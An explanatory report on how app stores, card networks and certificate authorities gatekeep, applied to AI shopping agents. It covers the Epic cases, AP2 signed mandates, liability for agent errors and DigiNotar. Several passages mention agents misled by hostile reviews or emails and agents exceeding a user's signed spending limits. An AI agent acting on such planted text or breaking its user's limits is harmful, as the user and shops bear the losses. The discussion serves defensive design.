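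Apple says it rejected more than 1.9 million of about 7.7 million app submissions in 2024, and Google says it kept 2.36 million rule-breaking apps out of its Play store that year. These numbers are a poor measure of how many dangerous apps the stores block. Apple also rejects apps that crash, lack information or break its payment rules, and it can reject the same app several times.

Platon Kotzias, Juan Caballero and Leyla Bilge used a security company's logs to study app installations on 12 million Android devices from June to September 2019. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations but 67% of the unwanted ones, which include malware and milder nuisances such as aggressive advertising. Other app stores accounted for 5.7% of installations and more than 10% of the unwanted ones. Google Play was therefore safer per installation, though most unwanted apps still came through it because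 it is so large. The comparison does not show what would happen if a rival store reviewed apps as well as Google does, because many of the other stores review apps less carefully and their users may take more risks.

Apple's strongest evidence came from its own computers, because Mac users can install software from anywhere. MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2021) reports that Federighi, the company's software chief, testified that the Mac had an unacceptable level of malware and that the iPhone would be overrun if it worked the same way. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found "some evidence" that Macs had more malware than iPhones, and cited an outside report that Android phones did too, because of apps that pose as harmless. According to MacStories, she saw little dispute that "completely unrestricted sideloading [installing apps from outside the official store] would increase malware infections".

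Review also fails, sometimes on a large scale. In 2015 developers in China unknowingly built apps with a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools, and Apple's reviewers approved the infected apps. According to emails that emerged in the Epic case, 128 million customers had downloaded them. The developers were genuine and the apps did what they advertised, so the reviewers had little reason to suspect them.

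### Notarisation on the Mac

Apple already checks software that it doesn't sell. Mac developers can distribute an app through Apple's store, another store or a website. They can also send it to Apple for an automated malware scan called notarisation. If the app passes, users can open it without a warning that Apple has not checked it. Apple can later revoke its approval, and Macs will then block the app wherever it came from.

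Apple's notarisation scan is weaker than full review because no person looks at the app. In August 2020 Apple notarised copies of Shlayer, a common Mac adware program, and revoked its approval only after researchers reported them. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that Epic had not shown that notarisation alone would protect iPhone users as well as Apple's current system does.

But Epic also proposed keeping the human reviewers. Apple would scan and review each app and return it to the developer, who could then sell it in any store. The court accepted that this would "clearly" be about as effective for security and privacy, because it kept every element of Apple's review. Epic lost on this point because it had not explained how Apple would be paid for developers' use of its technology. On the court's reasoning, Apple needed to be the only seller more to collect payment than to protect users.

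Nobody has tested the proposal on iPhones. A reviewer who doesn't run the store also cannot stop the store from promoting a scam or refusing a refund. Still, an assessor could test an AI agent and sign the result, and banks and shops could check the signature themselves. The assessor would not need to handle the agent's requests or see what its users bought.

### Commissions and cheaper offers

Apple normally keeps 30% of what customers pay for digital goods inside iPhone apps, and 15% from small developers. It takes nothing from sales of physical goods. If the traveller buys a $10 French course in an app, at the 30% rate Apple keeps $3 and the app's maker gets $7.

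Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had set the 30% rate "almost by accident" and without regard to its costs, and that the store's operating margins had exceeded 75% for years. Apple's economist put the average commission at 4.7% in 2019, but only by counting free apps, and the judge found the figure unhelpful. Competition lowered commissions in the market for computer games, where the largest store, Steam, had long charged 30% but cut its rate to 20% after Epic opened a store that charged 12%. The evidence on whether Apple's rules had raised prices for users was mixed.

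Apple also forbade developers to tell customers inside an app that they could pay less elsewhere, a practice known as anti-steering. If the French course cost $8 on its maker's website, the app could not mention or link to the offer. The developer also could not email the offer to an address a customer had given when registering in the app. Most customers therefore had no way to learn what Apple's commission was costing them.

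There is less evidence that Apple favoured its own apps. A former head of app review said that Apple used review as a weapon against competitors, but Gonzalez Rogers found little objective support for this. One email described staff "boosting" certain apps above Dropbox in the store's search results, but a manager had immediately reversed the change. The evidence against device platforms is stronger outside their stores, as with the Android features Google had reserved for Gemini.

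### How Apple answered the court

Apple won most of the case. Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims, so Apple could keep its exclusive store and payment system. But she found that the steering ban broke California's unfair competition law and ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying.

Appeals delayed the order until January 2024. Apple then allowed links, but charged a 27% commission on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one. Apple had arrived at 27% by subtracting 3% for payment processing, although it knew that processing would cost developers more than 3%.

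On the $10 French course, the developer would owe Apple $2.70. If processing the card payment cost 50 cents, the developer would keep $6.80, less than the $7 it got from a sale through Apple. Some customers would also give up on the way to the website. If one in ten did, the developer would make $61.20 from ten interested customers instead of $70.

Apple had modelled this second effect, which it called "breakage", and estimated how much of it would make links unprofitable. It had considered restricting the links without charging a commission, or charging 27% with few restrictions, but chose both the commission and the restrictions. Developers could not put a link on the page where customers chose what to buy, or give a "button" a visible outline. Customers who followed a link saw a full warning screen saying that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web.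 Apple's staff had discussed making the screen "scarier" and preferred the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary".

Apple defended all this as protection for users, but it required no such warning when an app sent people to a website to buy physical goods, which can involve the same card and risk of fraud. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on linked purchases. She found that Phil Schiller, a senior executive, had argued for complying with the order, and that chief executive Tim Cook had sided with the finance team.

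The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025, in an opinion by Milan Smith, who later wrote the Perplexity ruling. Smith compared Apple's commission with Maryland's attempt two centuries earlier to tax a national bank that it could not ban. But the court thought a permanent ban on all commissions went too far. Apple may recover the costs genuinely necessary to support links, with some payment for its technology, but may not charge for the security and privacy features it provides for those links. The AI AGENT Act would be more favorable to host platforms because it would let them consider risk when setting a fee.

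### What the Supreme Court could change

Apple cannot charge a link-out fee until the district court approves a rate. According to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), in August 2026 Apple proposed 15% for most apps, 10% for subscription renewals and partner programmes, and 5% for small developers. Epic says Apple's own numbers support a fee of zero. As of mid-November, the court had not set a rate.

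The U.S. Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) on 11 January 2027. The question is whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating an order's "spirit" when the order does not mention the conduct. The 2021 order did not mention commissions. Levytam (2026) reports in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* that Microsoft and Spotify also want the Court to uphold the contempt ruling.

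Apple has a fair point that companies should be able to tell in advance what an order forbids. But a judge who orders a platform to admit competitors cannot list every fee, delay and warning that might keep them out. If Apple wins, American judges will have to write much more detailed orders, and a platform may go unpunished the first time it uses a method they overlooked.

### Rival stores inside Google Play

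Google did worse in court than Apple, although Android allows other stores. In December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly over Android apps. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Google had discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling rival stores and tried to hide this. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry competing stores inside Google Play and share its catalogue of apps with them.

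Epic and Google later proposed a settlement that would have avoided these changes. Nancy Rose, an economist who advised the court, doubted the settlement would let competitors catch up in a reasonable time, since developers prefer the store with the most users and users prefer the one with the most apps. The companies withdrew it in July 2026. *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) explains that American apps now become available to the approved stores unless their developers opt out. The commentator John Gruber expects the big developers to opt out, which would leave the new stores with thin catalogues.

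Google began carrying rival stores on 22 July, but they were hard to find. At a hearing on 13 August, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and got Walmart and other physical shops, but no rival app stores. Users who found one had to press "View" before an "Install" button appeared, a step that ordinary apps do not require. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*, reports that Judge Donato gave Google a week to remove such obstacles. He wanted the search to work even for queries that were only "70 percent properly phrased".

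That standard is rough, but anyone can test it by running a few dozen searches. Donato also wants monthly reports during the three-year injunction, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. A court can supervise a search box and an install button this closely, but it would find it much harder to supervise thousands of decisions about which agents are safe.

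### The European steering cases

The Digital Markets Act already requires gatekeepers to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers and direct them to those offers, free of charge. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaking this rule. The Paypers reports that the Commission objected to both technical and contractual barriers. Apple responded in June 2025 by introducing separate charges for finding the customer, for store services and for its technology.

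On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €430 million over its steering terms on Google Play. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that Google may charge for helping a developer find a new customer, but that it charged too much and for too long. The rest of the €890 million was for favouring Google's own shopping, hotel and other services in its search engine. Google had 60 days to comply, after which it risked further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission said the changes Google had already made to its steering terms were good progress, but it still had to assess them.

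According to Android Authority (2026), Google objects that the decision creates a loophole around app review. This objection has some force when a developer sends users to another store to download an app that Google has not checked, but much less when an app that Google has already reviewed links to a website for payment.

Google began allowing other payment methods in several large markets in June 2026, but it introduced new service fees at the same time, according to iClarified's *Google Opens Play Store to Alternative Payments Under Epic Settlement* (2026). In Britain, the CMA proposed in July to end Apple's and Google's restrictions on developers steering users to payment options outside their app stores, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Google hit with $1bn EU fine for Play Store and search shenanigans*.

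### Orders that leave the operator in place

In each of these cases, the company lost but kept control of the store. It could permit the option the order required and still decide how much to charge for it, where to display it and what users saw before reaching it. A device platform ordered to admit outside agents could similarly charge a security fee, add a slow permission screen or show a warning only for other companies' agents.

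The US Ninth Circuit's rule on buttons is a better model for such an order, because it compares how the operator treats itself with how it treats others. Apple may stop a developer from making an outside link more prominent than Apple's own payment option, but must allow the link the same size, font and position. A regulator could similarly require the operator to show the same warning before a purchase by Gemini as before one by ChatGPT, unless it had evidence that one agent was more dangerous.

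Who gains from delay also matters. Apple collected or deterred payments under its 27% rule for more than 15 months before the contempt order. Now it earns nothing from links until the court approves a fee, so it has a reason to propose one quickly and support it with evidence. Under the AI AGENT Act, delay would instead hurt refused agents, because the Act provides no temporary access while they appeal.

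Regulators should also measure what users manage to do. Apple's rules technically allowed links, but by May 2024 Apple had produced no evidence that any large developer was willing to use them on those terms.

### The case for a single accountable store

The best argument for letting one store control which apps people can install is that most people cannot judge whether software is safe. A user can tell that a budgeting app is ugly, but not that it copies her contacts. If one company checks every app by the same rules, she doesn't have to judge for herself, and she knows whom to blame if something goes wrong. With several stores, a criminal only has to get a harmful app past the store with the weakest checks and then persuade her to use that store.

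Many people seem to value this protection. In surveys that the Ninth Circuit cited, 50% to 62% of iPhone users said security and privacy were an important part of their choice of device. Even Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, testified that he had bought an iPhone partly for this reason. The court also noted that people who prefer lower prices and more open distribution can buy an Android phone, so Apple's closed store adds to consumers' choices.

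The evidence supports careful review and a common minimum standard more strongly than it supports having only one store. Apple's rivals could sell apps that Apple had reviewed, and Google already requires approved stores to block malware and provide ways to update and remove apps. A platform can therefore set a security standard for other operators without taking over their business, though someone has to stop it from setting the standard to suit itself.

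A single accountable company also works less well when neither users nor developers can easily leave. Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had been slow to hire reviewers or adopt automated tools, despite the store's high margins. Apple had about 500 human reviewers at the time. Competition from another store might have pushed Apple to spend more on the protection it used to justify its control.

Agents would need more from a reviewer than apps do. An app's code stays mostly the same until its next update, but an agent that behaves well in testing may do something harmful when it reads a hostile email a week later. The reviewer would have to keep testing agents after release and investigate failures. A platform that did this for competing agents would learn a great deal about how they work.

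## Payment networks

If the traveller's agent finds a suitcase at a shop neither has used before, the shop wants to be sure of getting paid, and she of getting her suitcase. Card networks have handled this problem for decades. Visa and Mastercard, the two largest outside China, write the rules under which banks and shops deal with one another's customers, and run the computers that carry messages between them. They don't lend to shoppers or hold their money.

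### A $100 suitcase

Suppose the suitcase costs $100 and the traveller pays with an American credit card. The shop sends the card details to its acquirer, the company that handles its card payments. The acquirer sends a request through the network to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. The issuer, not the network, checks her credit limit, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment.

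The shop receives less than $100 because the issuer keeps an interchange fee, typically 2% to 2.5% on American credit cards, and the network and the acquirer each charge a smaller fee. The example below uses 2% for interchange and invented but plausible figures for the other two fees.

| Who | Share of the $100 | Role if she disputes the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | $97.50 | Usually bears the loss unless it can prove its case |
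| Issuer | $2.00 | Refunds her first |
| Acquirer | $0.35 | Recovers the money from the shop, or pays if the shop can't |
| Network | $0.15 | Writes the dispute rules and decides contested cases |

These fees depend heavily on the law. The EU caps interchange at 0.3% for consumer credit cards and 0.2% for debit cards. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve limited large banks to about 27 cents on a $100 debit purchase, but US credit cards have no such cap.

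The card network sets the interchange fee, and the bank that issued the card collects it. A network that wants more banks to issue its cards can offer them a higher fee, so competition between networks may raise what shops pay, and few shops can respond by refusing Visa.

American merchants have fought Visa and Mastercard's swipe fees in court for two decades. BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026) reports that a revised settlement won preliminary approval in June. It would lower rates by 0.1 percentage points for five years, or ten cents on a $100 purchase, and cap them at 1.25% for standard consumer cards. Adams's *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (2026) reports that retailers' lobbyists attacked the settlement within hours and analysts predicted an appeal.

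### Why strangers accept each other's cards

Once the issuer approves the payment, the shop knows it will probably be paid, but the traveller still doesn't know whether the shop will send the suitcase. If it doesn't, she relies on the chargeback, a procedure that takes a disputed payment back from the shop.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes what happens when a cardholder did not authorise a payment. The issuer generally refunds her, then uses the network's rules to pass the loss to the acquirer and ultimately the shop, unless the shop has good enough evidence that she authorised it. Losses from goods that never arrive can be passed on in the same way. If the shop has gone bankrupt, the acquirer bears the loss.

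The acquirer therefore has a strong reason to investigate a shop before signing it up, to hold back some of a risky shop's takings, and to drop a shop that attracts too many disputes. An app store reviewer who approves a fraudulent app faces no comparable financial loss. Refunds also let the system tolerate some mistakes in admitting shops, so an issuer can approve a payment to an unfamiliar shop without first proving that it is honest.

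Visa handled a record 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to a news item in Constantine Cannon's *Payments News Update* (2026). Visa processes more than 250 billion payments a year, so fewer than one in 2,000 is disputed. Some disputes are dishonest. For example, a customer who received a suitcase can claim that it never came, and contesting the claim may cost a small shop more than the suitcase is worth.

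Liability rules can also spread a security measure faster than an order would. In October 2015, the networks shifted losses from counterfeit-card fraud in most American shops from the issuer to the shop's side if the card had a chip that the shop's terminal could not read. Shops could keep their old terminals, but millions replaced them. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three quarters at shops with chip terminals. Criminals moved to online purchases, which the chip did not protect.

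Some of this protection comes from Congress. American law has limited a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 since the 1970s, and it gives her a right to dispute charges for goods that don't arrive. The networks' "zero liability" promises go beyond this legal minimum.

### From bank associations to listed companies

Visa began as BankAmericard, which Bank of America launched in California in 1958 and later licensed to other banks. In 1970 the banks took over the programme through an association they owned together, which became Visa in 1976. A rival group of banks had founded Mastercard's predecessor in 1966.

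Early on, no bank wanted to depend on a card system owned by a competitor, and joint ownership of Visa and Mastercard solved that problem. But the banks that owned the two associations also collected the interchange fees that the associations set. The associations also excluded competitors by barring member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards, until the US government won an antitrust ruling that an appeals court upheld in 2003.

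Mastercard listed on the stock exchange in 2006 and Visa in 2008. This made it harder to describe interchange as a price that competing banks had fixed among themselves. It did little for shops, because a listed network still needs banks to issue its cards and still has a reason to reward them. The Agentic AI Foundation resembles the early associations in that its members have to trust rivals to share control. But the foundation collects no fee on tool calls, which removes the strongest temptation the banks faced.

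### Security rules that also protect the networks

The networks write security rules through two bodies. EMVCo, which six card networks own, maintains the standards for chips, contactless payments and tokens. The PCI Security Standards Council, which five networks founded in 2006, sets requirements for anyone who stores or handles card numbers. Both bodies' rules protect even people who don't know about them, because a shop that encrypts card numbers or never keeps them has much less for a thief to steal.

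The same rules make it harder to do without the networks. A small shop often meets PCI's requirements by paying a large processor to handle card data, and a new payment company has to design its systems around standards that its biggest competitors control.

Tokens are a good security measure that can become a barrier. A token is a substitute card number that works only in limited circumstances, for example on one phone, so thieves who steal it can do little with it elsewhere. But somebody has to turn the token back into the real number to complete a payment, and that is often the network that issued it.

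American law requires every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, so that a shop can choose the cheaper one. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission accused Mastercard of undermining that choice by refusing to convert its tokens for competing networks when customers paid online through digital wallets. Mastercard accepted an order to convert them.

Agents could bring the problem back. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, since April 2026 Visa's public rules have required agents' payments to use a provisioned token and meet Visa's own specifications for verifying identity. A regulator could accept the token requirement, since an agent should not carry a reusable card number, and still require Visa to convert the tokens for other debit networks on equal terms.

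### The Justice Department's case against Visa

The US Justice Department alleges in *U.S. v. Visa, Inc.*, filed on 24 September 2024, that Visa has excluded rivals from debit payments for years. According to Payments Dive, the central claim is that Visa uses its dominance to impose agreements on merchants and banks that shut out other debit networks, and pays financial technology companies not to become competitors. Visa handles more than 60% of American debit payments.

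The government particularly objects to discounts that a merchant loses if it sends too many payments elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop takes a million debit payments a year. A rival network could carry 200,000 of them, but the other 800,000 can only go through Visa. Visa charges 15 cents a payment if the shop keeps the 200,000 with Visa, and 20 cents if it moves them to the rival.

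If the shop uses Visa for all one million payments, it pays Visa $150,000. If it moves 200,000 of them to the rival, Visa's bill for the remaining 800,000 rises to $160,000. Even if the rival charged nothing, the shop would be $10,000 worse off. An ordinary volume discount would be harmless if the rival could compete for all one million payments, so the harm depends largely on how many of them have no alternative to Visa.

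Visa denies running a monopoly. In its formal response, it defended its practices as legitimate, "procompetitive" and partly a reply to the debit regulations Congress introduced, Payments Dive reported. Merchants benefit from lower prices, and Visa has competitors. The government has to prove that the discounts cost the public more by weakening competition than they save.

Judge John Koeltl refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Visa Escapes Federal Damages Claims From Cardholders, Merchants* (2025) reports that he let plaintiffs in parallel private suits seek changes in Visa's conduct but not damages under federal law. The parties have until 29 January 2027 to finish discovery (the exchange of evidence). Payments Dive expects a trial in 2028 if they don't settle, and one lawyer it interviewed put the chance of a settlement above 50%.

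A second lawyer there said that the alleged monopoly "runs through contracts rather than through a merger or a product design." The same problem could arise in the mediation layer. A network could publish an open protocol for agents, admit every agent that applied, and then sign discount agreements that made it expensive for shops to use any other network.

### Pix and UPI

Brazil and India built national systems that move money directly between bank accounts in seconds. The Central Bank of Brazil owns and runs Pix, writes its rules and supervises the banks that use it. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company that banks own and India's central bank regulates.

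| | Pix | UPI |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2020 | 2016 |
| Payments in 2024 | More than 60 billion | About 172 billion |
| Payments per inhabitant | About 300 | About 120 |
| Cost to a person paying | Free | Free |
| Cost to a shop | Its bank may charge | No fee on ordinary payments from a bank account |

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2022 that Pix cost Brazilian merchants 0.22% of a payment on average, compared with 2.2% for credit cards. In India, merchants pay nothing to accept UPI payments, and the government subsidizes part of the cost to banks and payment apps. Payment companies have long complained that the subsidy is too small.

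The prices cover different services. A credit card includes a loan and a right to dispute a purchase. Pix has a refund procedure for fraud and technical errors, but not for disputes with a shop, such as one over the wrong suitcase. After a fraud, the victim's bank can recover only what the thief has left in an account, so Brazil's central bank now requires banks to trace the money through later accounts too.

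The Indian government counted about 1.34 million UPI frauds in the year to March 2024, roughly one in every 100,000 payments. Many victims never report a fraud, so the true rate must be higher. In October 2025 NPCI removed a feature that let one person request money from another. Criminals had exploited it by sending requests that some recipients approved, thinking they were about to receive money.

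A public operator does not prevent break-ins at the firms that connect to its network. In mid-2025, criminals used an insider's credentials at C&M Software, which connects smaller Brazilian institutions to Pix, to steal about 800 million reais (roughly $150 million) from the accounts those institutions held at the central bank.

Brazil's central bank has a conflict of interest because it both runs Pix and regulates Pix's competitors. In June 2020, five months before Pix opened, WhatsApp launched payments in Brazil with Visa and Mastercard. The central bank suspended the service about a week later, saying it needed to assess the risks to competition and privacy. It let WhatsApp offer transfers between individuals the following year, when Pix already had tens of millions of users. The bank's concerns were reasonable, because WhatsApp was on nearly every Brazilian phone and could have dominated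 payments quickly. But the bank was about to launch a competing service, and a company suspended by a regulator that is also its competitor can appeal only to the courts.

In India, the conflict of interest comes from the banks that own NPCI, the operator of UPI. Two apps that don't belong to Indian banks, PhonePe and Google Pay, carry more than 80% of UPI payments. NPCI announced in 2020 that no outside app should carry more than 30%, and later postponed the deadline to the end of 2026. A cap would reduce dependence on two companies, but it would also help NPCI's own payment app, BHIM, and the banks that own NPCI. A separate regulator can at least review the rule, which makes India's division of roles somewhat safer than Brazil's, even though Brazil's operator has no shareholders who could profit from its rules.

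### Four schemes for purchases by agents

Both systems may soon have to deal with AI agents. In October 2025 NPCI began a trial with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay in which a user sets aside money to spend at a particular shop and ChatGPT can spend up to that amount. Most early schemes for agent payments, however, build on cards.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in 2025 with Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many merchants. Visa said the protocol would help merchants stop blocking genuine shopping agents as malicious bots. An approved agent signs its requests, and according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the merchant or the company carrying its web traffic checks the signature against Visa's registry. The request can also show whether the customer already has an account with the merchant. Separately, Visa offers to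 check that each payment matches instructions the user has authenticated.

Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly. In Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework*, a shop recognises a Mastercard-approved agent, which then types a one-time code into the ordinary card fields at checkout. A small shop therefore needs no new software. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which links a customer's identity and instructions to the result in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

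Google started the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which focuses on proving what the user authorised. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles the whole order. This protocol powered Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*.

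| Scheme | Who writes the rules | Who decides which agents to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Mastercard |
| Agent Payments Protocol | A working group of the FIDO Alliance | Each shop, wallet or agent provider, from its own list |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | The shops and AI companies that adopt it |

The open schemes are less independent of the card networks than the table suggests. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, and Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says this will keep the protocol "platform-agnostic". But the FIDO Alliance reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on agents' payments. The two companies know more about payment fraud than almost anyone, but they also have the most to lose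 if agents start paying by bank transfer. AP2's roadmap includes bank transfers through systems such as UPI and Pix. If card features advance while these remain on the roadmap, outsiders will have reason to ask whether the card networks' interests are causing the delay.

Visa is also preparing to profit whichever protocol succeeds. It sells shops a single connection, Intelligent Commerce Connect, which it says accepts payments started through several protocols, including the one from OpenAI and Stripe.

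### One signed instruction from user to shop

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to buy a blue cabin suitcase for no more than $120 while she is at work. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records that instruction in signed records called mandates. An "open" mandate contains her limits, and a "closed" one describes a particular purchase.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They include a public key that identifies the agent, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
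2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her wallet app, shows her the terms, and she signs them. Ordinary software must run this screen. A language model may not, because it might misstate what she is signing.
3. The agent finds a blue suitcase for $100. The shop sends back a signed checkout with the item and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout, so a change to the price or item would no longer match.
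5. Her wallet, and sometimes the card network, checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The shop checks the purchase mandate against the limits that concern it. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout, takes the payment and returns a signed receipt.

The agent shows each party only the limits that party needs to check. If the traveller is present when the purchase is completed, she can instead sign the exact checkout herself, so the shop doesn't have to interpret her limits.

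Like a British bank handling a recurring payment, the wallet can enforce the $120 limit even if a hostile product review has misled the agent. But it can enforce only limits that ordinary code can test. Price is easy to test, and "blue" can be tested if the mandate has a field for colour and the shop fills it in truthfully, but "sturdy" will probably never be testable.

AP2 has a weakness in how it prevents duplicate purchases. Its rule is that an agent must not present the same open mandate again unless the first attempt has failed. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a misled agent might ignore the rule. Two shops that don't communicate could then each accept a valid mandate, unless the wallet had recorded that it had already released a payment for that instruction.

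### When the agent buys the wrong thing

In *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, Visa executive Birwadker described to PYMNTS the case that remains unsolved. He asked for a blue bag, and his AI agent bought a black one. The agent had permission to buy, the card was valid, and the shop sent what the agent ordered.

Signed mandates help establish what happened. AP2's first version listed the evidence for several kinds of mistake but left each network to set its own liability rules. The current version does not cover dispute resolution. Combining the listed evidence with American law and card practice gives a rough idea of who bears the loss.

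| What went wrong | What the records would show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| She approved a checkout that showed a black bag | Her signature on the black bag | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
| The agent broke a limit she had signed | A mismatch between the limit and the purchase | Unsettled: the shop, or the agent provider if a contract says so |
| The agent kept to her limits but chose badly | Nothing wrong | The user, or the shop if she wins a card dispute |
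| The shop never sent the bag | No proof of delivery | The shop |

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, explains that a user's protection depends on how she pays. With a debit card or bank transfer, the law presumes that she authorised a payment if she gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent exceeded her instructions. A credit card protects her better, because she can dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice the shop then takes the loss, although it did nothing wrong.

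In Goodwin's hardest example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves her one hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. She could argue that any sensible instruction to buy a ticket means a ticket she can use. The agent provider could reply that she never asked for a longer connection. Statutes don't settle that argument, so a court would look at what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

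Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits based on those instructions and keep records. Goodwin points out that a company can follow all these rules and still face a claim from its own user. Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Worldpay, a payment processor, finds in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the division of losses among shop, issuer and agent provider is largely unresolved beyond plain fraud. Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya says in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) that companies are negotiating that division one contract at a time.

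Those negotiations favour whoever has the most bargaining power. Goodwin expects large merchants to push the risk onto agent providers and small merchants to bear it themselves. A small shop can show its refund terms before the agent pays, but it cannot inspect the agent's judgment.

A better default would make the agent provider pay when its agent breaks a limit the user has signed. The provider chose the model, can test it and sees its mistakes across many customers, so it can do the most to reduce them. The networks could write this into the terms of registration, much as they shifted the cost of counterfeit fraud in 2015. Bad choices within the limits are harder to handle. If all of them were refunded, a customer could order three suitcases through the agent, keep the one she liked and claim the other two were the agent's mistakes.

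Under this rule, a provider would need enough money or insurance to cover its agent's errors. OpenAI could manage that more easily than a start-up, and someone running free agent software at home might not be able to get insurance at all. A network could let such people pay with their own cards if they approved each checkout themselves, so that the record would show exactly what they had agreed to buy.

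## Certificate authorities

Before the traveller types her card number into an unfamiliar shop's website, she needs to know that the site belongs to the shop. Her browser checks this with a certificate, a signed file that links the site's address to a cryptographic key. Certificate authorities, most of them companies, sign these files. Since the 1990s, they have done for websites much of what a certifier or registry would do for AI agents.

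### How a browser recognises a site

1. The shop's server creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. The shop asks an authority for a certificate and proves that it controls its web address, for example by placing a file there that the authority has chosen.
3. The authority signs a certificate that contains the address, the public key and an expiry date.
4. When the traveller visits, the server sends her browser the certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
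5. The browser checks the address, the date and the signature. It accepts the certificate only if the signature leads back to an authority on a list that came with the browser or the operating system.

A basic certificate shows only that whoever runs the site controls its address. A fraudster who registers a plausible name for a suitcase shop can get a genuine certificate for it.

### Why the weakest authority matters

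A browser normally accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list. Even if Amazon buys its certificates from a careful authority, a careless one can still sign a certificate for Amazon's address. Amazon can publish a record of which authorities may issue certificates for it, but the record only works if the authorities check it, so it gives no protection against an authority that an intruder controls.

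Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a browser trusts 100 authorities and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 = 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

With 20 authorities the chance would be about 10%, but each would have more customers and be harder to remove. Real failures aren't independent. An intruder's signature found at the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 had also turned up after a break-in at another authority, Comodo, a few months earlier.

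### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

| Authority | Who exposed the problem | Who withdrew trust | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | A Gmail user in Iran | Browser makers and the Dutch government | Six days from the user's warning, 11 weeks from the break-in |
| Symantec | A researcher reading public logs | Google, Mozilla and other browser makers | 21 months from the researcher's report to full removal from Chrome |
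| Entrust | Browser makers and outside specialists, using public incident reports | Google, then Mozilla | Four and a half months from Google's decision, after six years of failures |

DigiNotar issued certificates for ordinary websites and for Dutch government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs how an intruder got into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July, after repairing a routine test that had stopped working. It cancelled the ones it found but missed one that covered Google's addresses. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

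On 28 August the Gmail user reported that Chrome was blocking Google's site. Chrome made an extra check on Google's own certificates, so it caught a false one that would have passed the ordinary checks. By then an attacker had been using the false certificate for weeks to intercept people's connections to Google. Browsers had checked its validity with DigiNotar's server, which logged requests from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. That figure only roughly indicates the number of victims. Checking with the issuer also reduces privacy, because the issuer could learn who visited which site, much as a central identity provider could learn which agents used which systems.

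The investigators identified 531 false certificates, but the intruder had tampered with logs kept on the same servers, so nobody could rule out others. The Dutch government and most browser makers had withdrawn trust by 3 September, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September. The government found it harder to stop using DigiNotar's certificates in its own systems. Those for its online services stayed valid until 28 September, and the tax administration kept some even longer.

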